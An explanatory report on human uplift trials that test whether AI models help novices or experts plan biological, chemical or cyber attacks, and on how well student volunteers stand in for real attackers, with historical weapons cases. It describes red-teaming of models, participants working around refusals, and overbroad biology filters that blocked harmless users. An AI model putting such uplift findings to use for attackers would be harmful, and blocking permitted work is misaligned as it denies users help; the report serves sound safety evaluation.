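# Whether volunteer and student samples can stand in for malicious actors

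## Why do studies of AI misuse rely on stand-ins?

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Most are randomised trials, modelled on drug trials. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group works with an AI model, while the control group usually has only ordinary internet access. Uplift is the change in performance that AI access causes.

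Researchers run trials of how AI affects people's performance on everyday work like programming and customer service, and also on tasks that would matter to someone planning a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network. The second kind of trial is meant to inform conclusions about threat actors, meaning people or groups that intend serious harm and might attempt it. Researchers cannot recruit threat actors, so they study students, professionals and paid volunteers instead. Any conclusion about attackers therefore depends on how well these participants can stand in for them.

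*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the design. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. This made the groups roughly alike at the start, so the researchers could have attributed any clear gap between them to the AI. They found no clear gap in completion of the core tasks, which four of the 77 finished, compared with five of the 76.

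Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the US research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. RAND's broad usage is the most practical, provided that human uplift studies also include trials in which AI had no effect on people's performance or made it worse.

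### What hangs on the results

AI developers use these studies to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The most direct example is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 527 volunteers with modest scientific training, or none in the nuclear case, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or a search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The model's contribution crossed the preset threshold only in the radiological domain. Before wider deployment, Amazon retrained the model to address the weakness and updated its content filter, and in a follow-up test the model was back under the threshold.

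Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) lists uplift trials as one source of evidence alongside automated tests, outside assessments and red teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company judged from the evidence as a whole that its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so it launched the model with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. In August it narrowed the filters, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Until then, many people with harmless questions got answers from a weaker model, so overestimating uplift also does harm.

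Governments also have an interest in evidence from human uplift studies. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists these studies among the ways developers can evaluate serious risks under the European Union's Code of Practice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that state laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations. They warn that a weak study can give officials false confidence or lead to rules that needlessly burden developers.

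### Why nobody recruits attackers

Malicious actors are very rare, at least where weapons of mass casualty are concerned. Gupta and colleagues report that a database of incidents involving non-state actors contains 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, fewer than the number of volunteers in a single trial by Hong and colleagues. The same database holds 387 chemical plots and 42 radiological ones. Computer crime is far more common, so scarcity matters less there, but the remaining obstacles still apply.

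Attackers also hide, and researchers could not recruit them by advertising, because anyone who answered truthfully would risk arrest. The people who did come forward would not be typical attackers. They would be boastful or very careless, and some might be undercover police.

Even if a researcher found enough real attackers, the trial would have to help half of them, and if that help worked, it would make would-be killers more capable. Even the control group would get weeks of practice. Ethics boards, which must approve research on people at universities and most research institutes, weigh the knowledge a study might yield against the harm it might do to participants and everyone else. It is hard to imagine a board approving this trial.

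The same limit restricts what researchers may ask of harmless volunteers. Gupta and colleagues write that nobody may carry out the attack plans from such a study, and that this makes the research unavoidably artificial. Their experts could only estimate whether each plan would work. Such a study substitutes volunteers for attackers and written plans for attacks, and either substitution can introduce error.

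### What practitioners say about their samples

The RAND study by Paskov and colleagues is useful because many uplift trials are reported publicly in only a few lines of results. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were then running one. They had approached 53, whom they found through published studies and by asking interviewees for more names. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers independently sorted each transcript into themes.

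The conversations covered 16 studies, three of which the interviewees did not expect to publish because of commercial or security concerns. Seven examined worst-case misuse by an attacker. All but one were randomised trials with an AI group and a control group, and samples ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The studies mainly used convenience sampling, recruiting people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

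Interviewees described two recruitment problems. The first is expense, which a larger budget can solve. One researcher who wanted to study lawyers settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. The second is that malicious actors cannot be recruited at any price, so researchers use a proxy sample, people studied in place of those they cannot recruit. Paskov and colleagues report that such proxies differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints. A student may take part for the fee, loses little by giving up and does not risk prison. These differences can affect a result in opposite directions. Hong's volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which many attackers would lack, but they also had a deadline, which an attacker may not have.

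Paskov and colleagues consider the standard remedies from older fields largely adequate for recruitment problems. That seems too optimistic for misuse studies, because the usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to recruit a better one, and they themselves say that nobody can do this.

The interview evidence is limited. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions and only one worked at an AI company, although developers run some of the trials that releases depend on. Interviews can also show what practitioners worry about, but not how large the resulting errors are. They are still useful evidence that the people who run these studies regard their own samples as a central weakness.

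This weakness is called a lack of external validity. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, tasks and times, while internal validity is whether the AI really caused the difference between the two groups in the trial. Assigning participants to groups at random protects internal validity because it makes the groups resemble each other. It doesn't make either group resemble people outside the trial, and neither does recruiting more students. Results from skilled professionals may not generalise either. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to attack their own systems, with and without AI, and cautions that the results may not carry over to other participants, tools or environments. As a modest remedy, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that researchers name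 the target population, the people a study is meant to inform about, and say what further evidence they would need before applying the result to anyone else.

### Success rate and uplift

Whether a poor match between volunteers and attackers spoils a result depends on whether one wants to know the success rate or the uplift. The success rate is the share of people who complete the task in one condition, such as with AI. Uplift is how much the AI changes that share. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

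| Sample | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Professionals | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1.17 |

A sample can mislead about the success rate and still be a sound guide to uplift. The students' 20 per cent success rate with AI is a very poor predictor of the professionals' rate, but in both samples ten more people in every hundred succeed because of the AI.

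Two samples can show the same uplift in percentage points but different uplifts as a ratio. Here, AI doubles the students' chances but raises the professionals' by only a sixth. In the cell-culture task that Hong and colleagues set, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the control group, which is an uplift of 13.5 percentage points or a ratio of about 1.25. A ratio alone does not show the success rates behind it. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. That ratio would fit a rise from 5 to 21 per cent or from 20 to 83 per cent.

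A developer deciding whether to release a model cares first about uplift, because it measures the danger the model adds. The success rate still matters because it indicates how dangerous people are once they have the model.

Even careful researchers sometimes confuse a high success rate with a large effect of AI. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with substantial training from their study, partly because they reasoned that existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. But in a study with a control group, experts in both groups would raise both success rates, and the gap between them might stay the same or shrink, because the AI has less to add for people who would have succeeded anyway. The researchers' other reason for excluding experts is stronger. Most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, which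 rules out experts.

### Which attacker?

That second ground works only because it specifies a type of attacker, and "malicious actor" covers people who have almost nothing in common except intent. An untrained individual has no relevant education, while a trained one may have anything from a few university courses to a doctorate. Either may be a lone actor, someone who plans and carries out an attack without a group's direction. An insider already has legitimate access to a laboratory or a network. An organised group can pool money, premises and skills, and a state-backed team can add specialist staff, secret data and the patience to work for years.

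Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect AI to help lone actors, groups, insiders and state teams differently. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of skill still holds them back. Groups can more easily turn the same information into action. Insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders. A state team may gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a small gain could matter more in absolute terms because of the team's other resources. Chan and colleagues base these expectations on the resources of each kind of actor, not on trials with each kind, but this is enough to support their recommendation that evaluators report uplift separately for each.

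Developers often leave the attacker vague. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in the published safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Microsoft's refers to low-skilled and medium-skilled actors, and four of the twelve developers describe no attacker for either weapons or computer attacks. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until someone has specified which actor it should represent. He proposes that evaluators fix six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These would specify many of an attacker's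 constraints, but they omit motive and willingness to take risks, which are among the hardest things to reproduce in a volunteer.

A sample is easier to assess when the actor it stands in for is named. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who seek known weapons. The other concerns well-resourced teams that try to develop new ones. For its June 2026 system card, the company ran a biological uplift trial with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate, a specialist in operations and an experienced user of AI. It listed the trial as evidence about new weapons. Each trio resembles a well-resourced team, though a small one. Its success rate would probably be too high for a lone graduate and too low for a state programme. It is much harder to say whether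 the trial would overestimate or underestimate uplift for these actors.

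## Who has taken part in these studies?

Most participants in published uplift trials have been university students, people with doctorates or employees of research organisations. The earliest studies, from 2023 and 2024, were a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a hackathon, and experiments by RAND and OpenAI. Later researchers recruited more people or gave them more realistic work. Hong and colleagues had novices work in a laboratory, as did Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The main trial on computer attacks is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The most recent trial is a small one from November 2026 in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the company published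 with its first openly downloadable model.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | About three groups of students without scientific training | Questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic | Chatbots gave relevant information; no control group |
| Hackathon, 2023 | Volunteers | Played attackers while questioning two versions of one model | The version without safeguards told some people much more; no control group |
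| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams of several types | Played attackers and planned a biological attack | No significant difference between plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Answered questions about creating a biological threat | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 employees of a US national laboratory | Harmless laboratory task, about three days | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without (first attempt) |
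| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates | Harmless laboratory tasks, 39 four-hour sessions | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 biology novices | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours each | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario | Scores of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
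| Aguirre and colleagues, 2026 | 157 people in several skill tiers | Hacking exercises, eight hours | Mostly no significant uplift in completing whole attacks |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people with little or no relevant training | Wrote attack plans in the role of an attacker, six hours | Uplift above the threshold in one domain of four |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 people without scientific training | Wrote a plan for a biological weapon, five hours | Median score of zero with either of two models; no internet-only group |

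### The first studies

Soice and colleagues (2023) describe the MIT exercise in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* They asked students without scientific training to find out what chatbots would tell a non-expert who wanted to cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied relevant information. Gupta and colleagues point out that the exercise had no control group. The students might have found the same information with a search engine.

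In the hackathon, Gopal and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether openly downloadable models would make it easier to obtain a pandemic virus. They asked participants to play people seeking one and gave them two versions of the same model, one with its safeguards and one without. This comparison measures how much the safeguards held back, but it also leaves out how much AI adds to what people can already find on the internet.

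In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time). But a trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the participants.

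OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. The experts with AI used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, while the students with AI used the ordinary version in ChatGPT. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Experts gained somewhat more than students, but their less restricted model may explain part of the gap. Few later biology trials have given experts and novices the same task, so this is still one of the few direct comparisons, though an imperfect one.

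DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes cyber war games that the lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, ran in June 2023. Participants had varying amounts of technical or hacking experience and used either ChatGPT or search engines and other existing online resources.

### Trials in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues report. It was the largest of its kind when they published it in February 2026. The group advertised for participants at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Participants had to be adults who could attend the whole trial and follow written safety instructions in English. Active Site turned away anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

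Under these rules, undergraduates made up 81 per cent of the sample, and the average age was between 23 and 24. Half the participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the remaining 18 per cent from the humanities or elsewhere. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol. They came in for four hours a day, five days a week, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

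The researchers tried to reproduce the position of a novice who learns laboratory skills without help, and did not require anyone to play an attacker. They gave participants objectives but no written methods, blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post. They also forbade study between sessions, a restriction that no real attacker would face. But Active Site supplied the premises, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not show whether a participant could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project. They also warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

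Far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers expected. They had planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4 per cent would finish with AI and 18.8 per cent without it, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. In fact, 5.2 per cent finished with AI and 6.6 per cent without it, a ratio of 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

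The trial is much better evidence about the success rate than about uplift. Very few novices of this kind could finish in eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025, but whether AI helped them is uncertain. Partial progress suggests a modest benefit, since people with AI tended to get further through each task. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, which estimated the ratio of success with AI to success without it at 1.42 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

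There were soon two explanations for the weak result. Laboratory work might depend on practised manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, or the models might not have been good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which was right. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concentrated on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer and had to get right before the hands-on work could succeed.

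In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials seemed to have passed this step. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent (12 of 56) on the original count.

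Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper limit, because nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. People who planned correctly may also have been generally more capable. Even so, the finding weakens the argument that the volunteers' clumsiness explains the result. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat with the same kind of volunteers could therefore find more uplift. But these counts explain only the AI group's success rate, and uplift also depends on how many people in the control group planned badly.

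The Los Alamos pilot came earlier and was much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never done wet-lab work (hands-on work with chemicals or living material). They randomly assigned five to work with AI and five to work without it, and gave both groups a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Three people with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one person without AI. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

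Specialists also helped whenever a participant got stuck, and a lone attacker could not count on such help. The researchers concede that this makes it hard to tell how difficult the task was for people without AI.

They think harder than most about what their volunteers represent. In their view, a study can be realistic only for a stated attacker. If the concern is an unsophisticated person working alone, researchers should not provide expensive software or computing power, and the laboratory equipment should match what such a person could get. The measure of success should also depend on what the attacker wants. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue against aiming for statistical significance, partly because participants differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They would rather observe closely where people get stuck. This is a good way to learn how AI helps,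 but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much it helps, which a study of ten people cannot establish.

### Plans and problems on paper

Written tasks are cheaper than laboratory work, so researchers can recruit more people. Researchers can also set written tasks about work that would be too dangerous to carry out. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. Over 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked each one by hand, which left 527 usable participants. For chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants needed at least one university-level course in a relevant subject, which could be an advanced class at school. Anyone who had completed a relevant degree was excluded as overqualified. For nuclear plans, participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science,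 and there was no minimum.

The researchers left out people with no training in the first three domains because they thought such people could not carry out a model's instructions. This reason is questionable because uplift trials are meant to measure how far AI can make up for missing training, and the least trained people could have the most to gain.

Gupta's participants played attackers. Each read a profile, about a page long and based on real types of attacker, that described an invented person's life, path to extremism and motives. The scenario also set a target and a budget. Participants then spent six hours writing their plans in the first person, and one group returned for another four hours to revise its plans with the model. Unlike people answering an ordinary biology question, they had to work within someone else's means and aims. The experts who rated the plans were told to make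 some allowance for the time pressure, since a real attacker might spend weeks or months on a plan.

Reflection AI tested the kind of people whom Gupta and colleagues had excluded. An outside firm recruited participants with no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection dropped one more person, who did not finish. Each participant had five hours to write a hypothetical plan for a biological weapon with help only from the assigned model, and a specialist scored the plan against weighted criteria.

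The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One participant in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection AI accepts that the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

The trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot measure uplift in the usual sense. Its conclusion still has some support, because AI cannot have raised the scores of participants who got zero while using it. The conclusion fits the typical participant better than the one who scored 56. The trial doesn't show whether that person benefited unusually from the model or would have done well with a search engine too. Reflection AI says it chose the weapon and the type of attacker to produce evidence that would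 convince the widest range of people, which is a different aim from matching the people most likely to attempt an attack.

Anthropic has tested both novices and experts, often in small groups. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial with eight to ten people per condition, in which the company reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's novice trials contributed to its decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The company also had other evidence, but many people would be uneasy that such a small sample could influence such a large decision.

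For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best plan was not fully workable. The trial of five three-person teams for the June 2026 system card also used people with doctorates. Anthropic probably switched from novices to experts because of its thresholds. Once a company accepts that its models may help people with basic training, another novice trial adds little, but it still doesn't know how much the models help skilled teams.

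The 57 novices whom Zhang and colleagues studied worked on difficult biology problems relevant to misuse. They did not role-play or write attack plans. The study, from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had two separate samples. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did a single coding task, either with AI or without.

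The total of 57 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because six of the eight sets of problems rest on the ten people in the first sample, although each of them answered many questions. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff working on site. They earned 28 dollars an hour, and the programmers earned 50. Neither rate depended on performance, at least for most of the staff. The researchers argue that this left them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little incentive to work toward a better answer.

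The uplift was still large. Zhang and colleagues give an odds ratio of 4.16, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Novices with AI did better than experts working without it on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert results. The models working alone often did better still, so many participants were not getting the most out of them.

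The exception was a set of problems for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The two groups scored about the same on these, 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. A mistake in the instructions complicates this result, but the researchers plausibly explain that AI could no longer help by finding the paper, since everyone already had it. If so, uplift in the other tasks partly reflects how well the control group could search, and an attacker who already knows the literature might gain less from AI than these novices did.

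### Computer attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers, and Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They divided 157 people about equally between an AI group and a control group and sorted them into tiers by skill. The participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks on practice systems. The AI group could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

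Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers think AI gave them some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue. If so, it partly replaced determination that the volunteers lacked and some attackers already have.

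Safeguards also affected these results. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The laboratory participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models with the safety filters switched off. Their trial therefore measured what the underlying model can do, while the other measured a product as the public uses it. This difference is separate from who took part.

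The results soon became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) took the exercises that human participants had struggled with for eight hours with the help of chatbots, and gave them to AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on a computer themselves. The agents, built on models available in April 2026, solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people only had to step in when a program occasionally stopped responding.

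Whether volunteers resemble attackers matters a great deal when a chatbot gives advice and a person does the work, because the person's skill limits the result. That skill matters less when an agent does nearly all the work. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the software could now solve these exercises, but they also stress that the practice systems had no active defenders.

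Skill may still matter more on realistic targets. In *Beyond Automation*, the testers with AI worked alongside an AI agent. When the researchers ran the same agent alone on the same target, it failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the network. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a different model from those in RAND's follow-up, so the contrast may be due as much to the model as to the difficulty of the target.

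### How far "novice" stretches

Most of these researchers call their participants novices or non-experts, but they define these terms differently. Active Site would have accepted a third-year biology student who had attended lectures but done almost no laboratory work, as would Gupta and colleagues for their biological plans, but Reflection AI would not. A graduate in English literature could have joined Active Site's trial or the one by Zhang and colleagues, but would have needed a biology course to join Gupta's biological group. A physicist with a doctorate who had never worked at a laboratory bench would have qualified as inexperienced at Los Alamos.

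| Study | What participants could have done before | What ruled them out |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Any level of education, including a biology course | More than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Any job at a national laboratory without wet-lab work | Previous wet-lab experience |
| Gupta and colleagues, biological plans | At least one relevant course, up to an unfinished degree | No relevant course, or a completed relevant degree |
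| Zhang and colleagues | Degrees in other subjects, including technical ones | More than a little experience of complex biological experiments |
| Reflection AI | Education up to undergraduate level outside STEM | A STEM background or a higher level of education |

These definitions cover different kinds of inexperience. Active Site and Los Alamos counted hands-on lab time, Gupta and colleagues counted courses, and Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. A person can have one kind of experience without another. Half of Active Site's sample came from biological fields, so many of its novices probably knew vocabulary and concepts that Reflection AI's participants had never encountered.

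Participants labelled as novices also vary in their experience with AI, which the label doesn't show. Active Site gave all its participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40 per cent of its AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were novices in biology, but some had previously evaluated language models or practised writing instructions for them.

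Differences between participants make it risky to compare results across studies. Zhang and colleagues found large uplift on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift in a laboratory. The two groups of novices also differed in their scientific background and their practice with AI, and the trials defined success differently. The results therefore don't establish that AI helps with knowledge but not with practical work, though that may well be true. To separate these possible causes, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of task.

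## Who has sought chemical and biological weapons?

Those who have sought chemical or biological weapons include two American college students, a Japanese cult worth at least half a billion dollars and, according to the FBI, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Some were students or graduates, many had no relevant training, and the most capable worked in funded teams. The table lists eight well-known cases.

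| Case | People and training | Resources | What limited or ended the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–95 | Chemist with a master's degree, former graduate student in virology, physicians, engineers | About $60 million spent on weapons | Biological work failed; police raids after the Tokyo attack |
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | Nurse and the commune's managers | The commune's own clinic and laboratory | Wider political plan collapsed; leaders fell out |
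| Al-Qaeda, Afghanistan, about 1999–2001 | Surgeon, government microbiologist, biology graduate | Income of about $30 million a year | US-led invasion |
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, 2014–17 | Engineer from a former state weapons programme, other professionals | Territory, industry, a captured university | Air strikes and loss of territory |
| R.I.S.E., Chicago, 1972 | Two college students and a few recruits | Access to teaching and hospital laboratories | Recruits informed the authorities |
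| Bruce Ivins (FBI's named suspect), US, 2001 | Microbiologist with a doctorate | His employer's laboratory | Died before prosecutors charged him |
| Cologne couple, 2018 | No publicly known scientific training | A private flat | Intelligence tip and arrest |
| Gujarat physician, 2025 (alleged) | Medical degree | Two alleged associates | Arrest |

### Groups with money and members

Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls this the most extensive programme of its kind yet found outside a state. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his colleagues wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum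 Shinrikyo*, they interviewed key members at length, including some on death row. Researchers have rarely had such direct evidence from perpetrators.

The cult was very wealthy and had educated members. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that it spent about 60 million dollars in today's money on weapons, out of a fortune of between 500 million and 2 billion. A chemist with a master's degree led the work on nerve agents, and a former graduate student in virology led the biological work. Physicians and engineers helped them, while other members supplied labour, premises and cash, which required no scientific knowledge.

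Aum succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a trained chemist can work from written instructions, while biology requires practical experience. CNAS also found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. Bleek concludes that failure did not deter the cult. A less committed group might have stopped after the first year.

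Uplift can vary even within one organisation, as Aum illustrates. Its chemists managed without AI, so a chatbot could have added little to their chance of success, though it might have saved them time. Its biologists had much more room to improve. A single measure of "uplift for Aum" would have averaged two very different situations.

The Rajneeshees needed far less expertise. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh at a commune in rural Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning because they wanted to keep local voters at home during a county election. W. Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, reconstructed the case in his survey *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*. A small circle around the commune's manager made the decisions, and the nurse who ran its medical services oversaw the work, using the commune's clinic and laboratory. The group apparently dropped the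 idea of a larger attack when its plan to win the election failed for other reasons.

Al-Qaeda set up its biological programme in Afghanistan in about 1999. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon and the group's second-in-command, recruited a Pakistani government microbiologist and later a Malaysian with an American degree in biological sciences. Neither was a weapons specialist. Righetti puts the group's annual income at about 30 million dollars and the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about 900,000 dollars, both adjusted for inflation, so the group could probably have paid for a modest laboratory. The US-led invasion ended the programme after two or three years. Nobody can tell whether the recruits would have succeeded with more time.

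Unlike the other groups, Islamic State held territory. When it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it gained a university, industrial sites and the people who worked in them. An engineer from Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme helped to lead Islamic State's programme, and a geologist from Iraq's industry ministry also joined. The group's chemical attacks peaked between 2014 and 2017, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), which describes the databases of weapons plots kept at the University of Maryland.

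Binder argues that researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents like these with terrorists. Insurgents often have more money and a more stable place to work. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the database, or 43 per cent, took place during an active insurgency. An undergraduate working alone for a few weeks is a poor stand-in for an insurgent group, and practising engineers with a budget and colleagues would be a closer match.

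### Very small groups and lone actors

R.I.S.E. comes closest to a typical student sample. Its founders were two Chicago college students, aged 18 and 19, who believed that humanity was destroying the natural world. They planned to kill most people with disease and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. They recruited a handful of others and began practical work in laboratories they had access to, but their means fell far short of their aim. Within months some of the recruits informed the authorities, who arrested the founders in January 1972. Both fled to Cuba while on bail.

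The FBI named Bruce Ivins as the person who posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, which killed five people in the United States. He was an expert, with a doctorate in microbiology and about two decades of work at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court heard the case. In 2011, a panel of the US National Academies concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had the knowledge, equipment and materials he needed, and an AI model would have added almost nothing.

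This fits a wider pattern. Binder finds that sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon, and that the ones on record are crimes involving insiders.

The couple in Cologne had no inside access and no publicly known scientific training. They supported Islamic State and had made a small quantity of a toxin at home by June 2018, when police acting on an intelligence tip arrested the husband. A German court convicted them both in 2020 and sentenced him to ten years in prison and her to eight. Binder mentions a British couple who planned an attack with the same toxin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. The woman in that couple was a pharmacist.

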